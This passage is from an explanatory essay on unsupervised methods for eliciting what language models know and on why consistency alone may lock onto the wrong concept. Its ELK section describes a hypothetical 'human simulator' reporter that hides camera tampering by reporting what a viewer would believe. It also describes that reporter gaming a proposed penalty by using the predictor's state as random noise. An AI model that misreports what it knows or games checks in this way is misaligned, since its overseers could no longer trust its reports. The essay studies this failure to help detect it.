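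In a dataset of political claims, each claim had separate, unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When prompted for political leaning, all methods followed the prompt. When prompted for factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. With maths problems, performance fell by over ten percentage points for most methods when the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered performance by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that features interfere more the more they stand out to the model, which fits the earlier results with bananas and sheds.

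Their second challenge concerns which kinds of claims the training data covers. If every claim in the training set is correct, the right answer is always "yes", but subtracting the averages rules out answering "yes" to everything. CCS and PCA did get worse in that setting. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual or better when every claim was incorrect, although the same problem should arise there. A more realistic test involved detecting malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% were safe. Performance was measured as the probability of ranking a safe command sequence above a malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Methods trained on these commands never scored above 0.75, whereas a probe trained on separate easy questions scored 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

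Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and training probes on consistency together with a few easy labels. Both approaches helped in some settings, but not reliably. The researchers warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they lack the answers needed to check the results. The models were small by 2026 standards and some datasets were artificial, so the results do not give a failure rate for current systems.

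Other work from 2026 disagrees mainly about what coherence can guarantee, rather than about the facts. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends these methods as a form of regularisation, which means preferring simple solutions to avoid overfitting. It measures the simplicity of a set of answers by how briefly the pretrained model could encode them, and the most coherent set has the shortest code. On this view, a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest available sample of text. This explains why coherence can work so well, but it also makes the outcome depend on the prior, which gives a short code to false beliefs that most people share.

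Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues make the same point in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), where they expect failures if some prominent and consistent human beliefs are wrong. They also found that ICM nearly matched correct labels with 2,000 training examples, but correct labels gained more with about 30,000. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which labels it generated itself can't do.

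### The reporter that predicts what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a version of the problem before all these experiments. In its thought experiment, a model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner picks actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, but the video it predicts would still look fine.

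The researchers want a *reporter*, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on people's answers about situations that people can judge. An honest reporter translates what the predictor represents. Another possibility, the *human simulator*, works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

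| Diamond in the vault | Cameras tampered with | Diamond on screen | Honest reporter | Human simulator | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The reporter corresponds to the concept extractor and takes the predictor's state as input. The concept is "the diamond is in the vault", and the rule linking it to the training signal is that people's answers are true. The support consists of the first two rows, on which both reporters score perfectly. The human simulator resembles the parity shortcuts that were right on all the training data and wrong only on the missing combination.

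The analogy fails because the rule here is wrong when the video is misleading. The theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes that K is correct everywhere, so filling gaps in the data can only remove wrong solutions. But if people labelled the third row from the video, they would write "yes", and training would then penalise the honest reporter and keep the human simulator. Extra examples help only if somebody knows the correct labels. The reporter also receives direct labels for the concept, which most neuro-symbolic predictors don't.

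Penalties on the reporter can fail much as the entropy term did with digits. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator would often give the same answers even when that state differed. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick which of the worlds consistent with the video to describe. If simulating a person is simpler than translating the predictor, this strategy is also simpler than translation.

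These are thought experiments about the worst case, and they don't show that training would produce a human simulator. The probes that tracked Alice's opinion are the closest experimental counterpart, but word matching could be a simpler explanation for their results.

### Tests on language and vision-language models

No one yet knows whether ordinary language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. Marconato and colleagues list this as an open question in their 2026 overview, and they expect that the theory will have to be extended to cover models without a separate concept extractor and inference layer. A strict test would need known rules, annotated concepts, and near-perfect answers that the model derives from the concepts it reports.

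The closest finding they cite is by Stein and colleagues, who described *symbol hallucinations* in 2025. They prompted models to solve a task by producing concepts and a program that computes the answer from them. Some of the concepts were poorly grounded, but the answers were still highly accurate. For example, a model could write the program "stop if there is a red light" and then report a red light in every image with a pedestrian. Because the model also writes the rule, there is no fixed K whose ambiguity could explain the error, so it looks more like a joint shortcut.

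Work on models that process images and text gives weaker evidence. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept-RuleNet* that when systems derive their symbols only from class names, the symbols have little connection to the images. Their system collects visual concepts from training images. A language model then combines these into rules, and a separate vision model checks how strongly each concept is present. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) tested whether models could identify the concept behind a few example images. In one puzzle about roundness, Qwen3-VL proposed a complicated rule and missed the simple one, but it succeeded when it supplied the building blocks for an explicit program. An error like this is easier to catch than a shortcut, since a rule that misses the concept should also misclassify new images.

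### Objections to the parallel

Pretraining is the best reason to doubt the parallel. The digit classifier in MNIST-EvenOdd was not trained on any uses of the symbol "4", whereas a language model has been trained on many sentences containing "pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work like concept supervision and multi-task learning combined, because a model that matches images to captions has to distinguish colours and shapes. ICM's results and its recovery from wrong starting labels support this.

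But pretraining also teaches a model what other people believe. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing the views of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so more consistency rules may not exclude it. For example, on the political claims in the 2026 tests, the methods picked out the wrong property even though the models had learned the relevant words.

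In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues put ICM's labels into a model's prompt as examples and compared them with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The model always did better with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. This is encouraging when that understanding is right, but when it is wrong, the errors follow a pattern the model learns easily, as they do in a reasoning shortcut.

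The theory is also limited because a language model has no fixed list of concepts. The counting theorem compares true concept vectors with predicted ones, so without a list it can't give a number of shortcuts for a chatbot. The proof about CCS still applies, because it counts sets of answers to given questions and holds whatever concepts the model uses internally. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, treats the mismatch between an AI's model of the world and a person's as part of the problem, and describes learning to map between them as the core difficulty.

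There may also be no true concept to find. People disagree about which poem is better, and Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows. "Wrong concept" then has no clear meaning. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments on film reviews or maths, where the right answers are known and the methods still followed something other than those answers.

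A method should at least be unsure about questions that have no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and measured what share of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. The share would be close to 100% for a method that was confident only about the maths, and about 50% for one equally confident about both. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well, but the share was below 60% for all of those trained without labels or only on easy questions.

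Finally, the evidence so far shows that this fault can occur, but not how often it does. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a philosophical paper, concedes that its two case studies "establish possibility, not prevalence", but argues that a possibility is enough to refute the general assumption that coherent explanations are well grounded. The same argument applies to the distracted probes, which refute the claim that consistency alone identifies the truth. To find out whether a particular model has this fault, an engineer still needs some questions with known answers, including questions on which the truth differs from the most popular belief.
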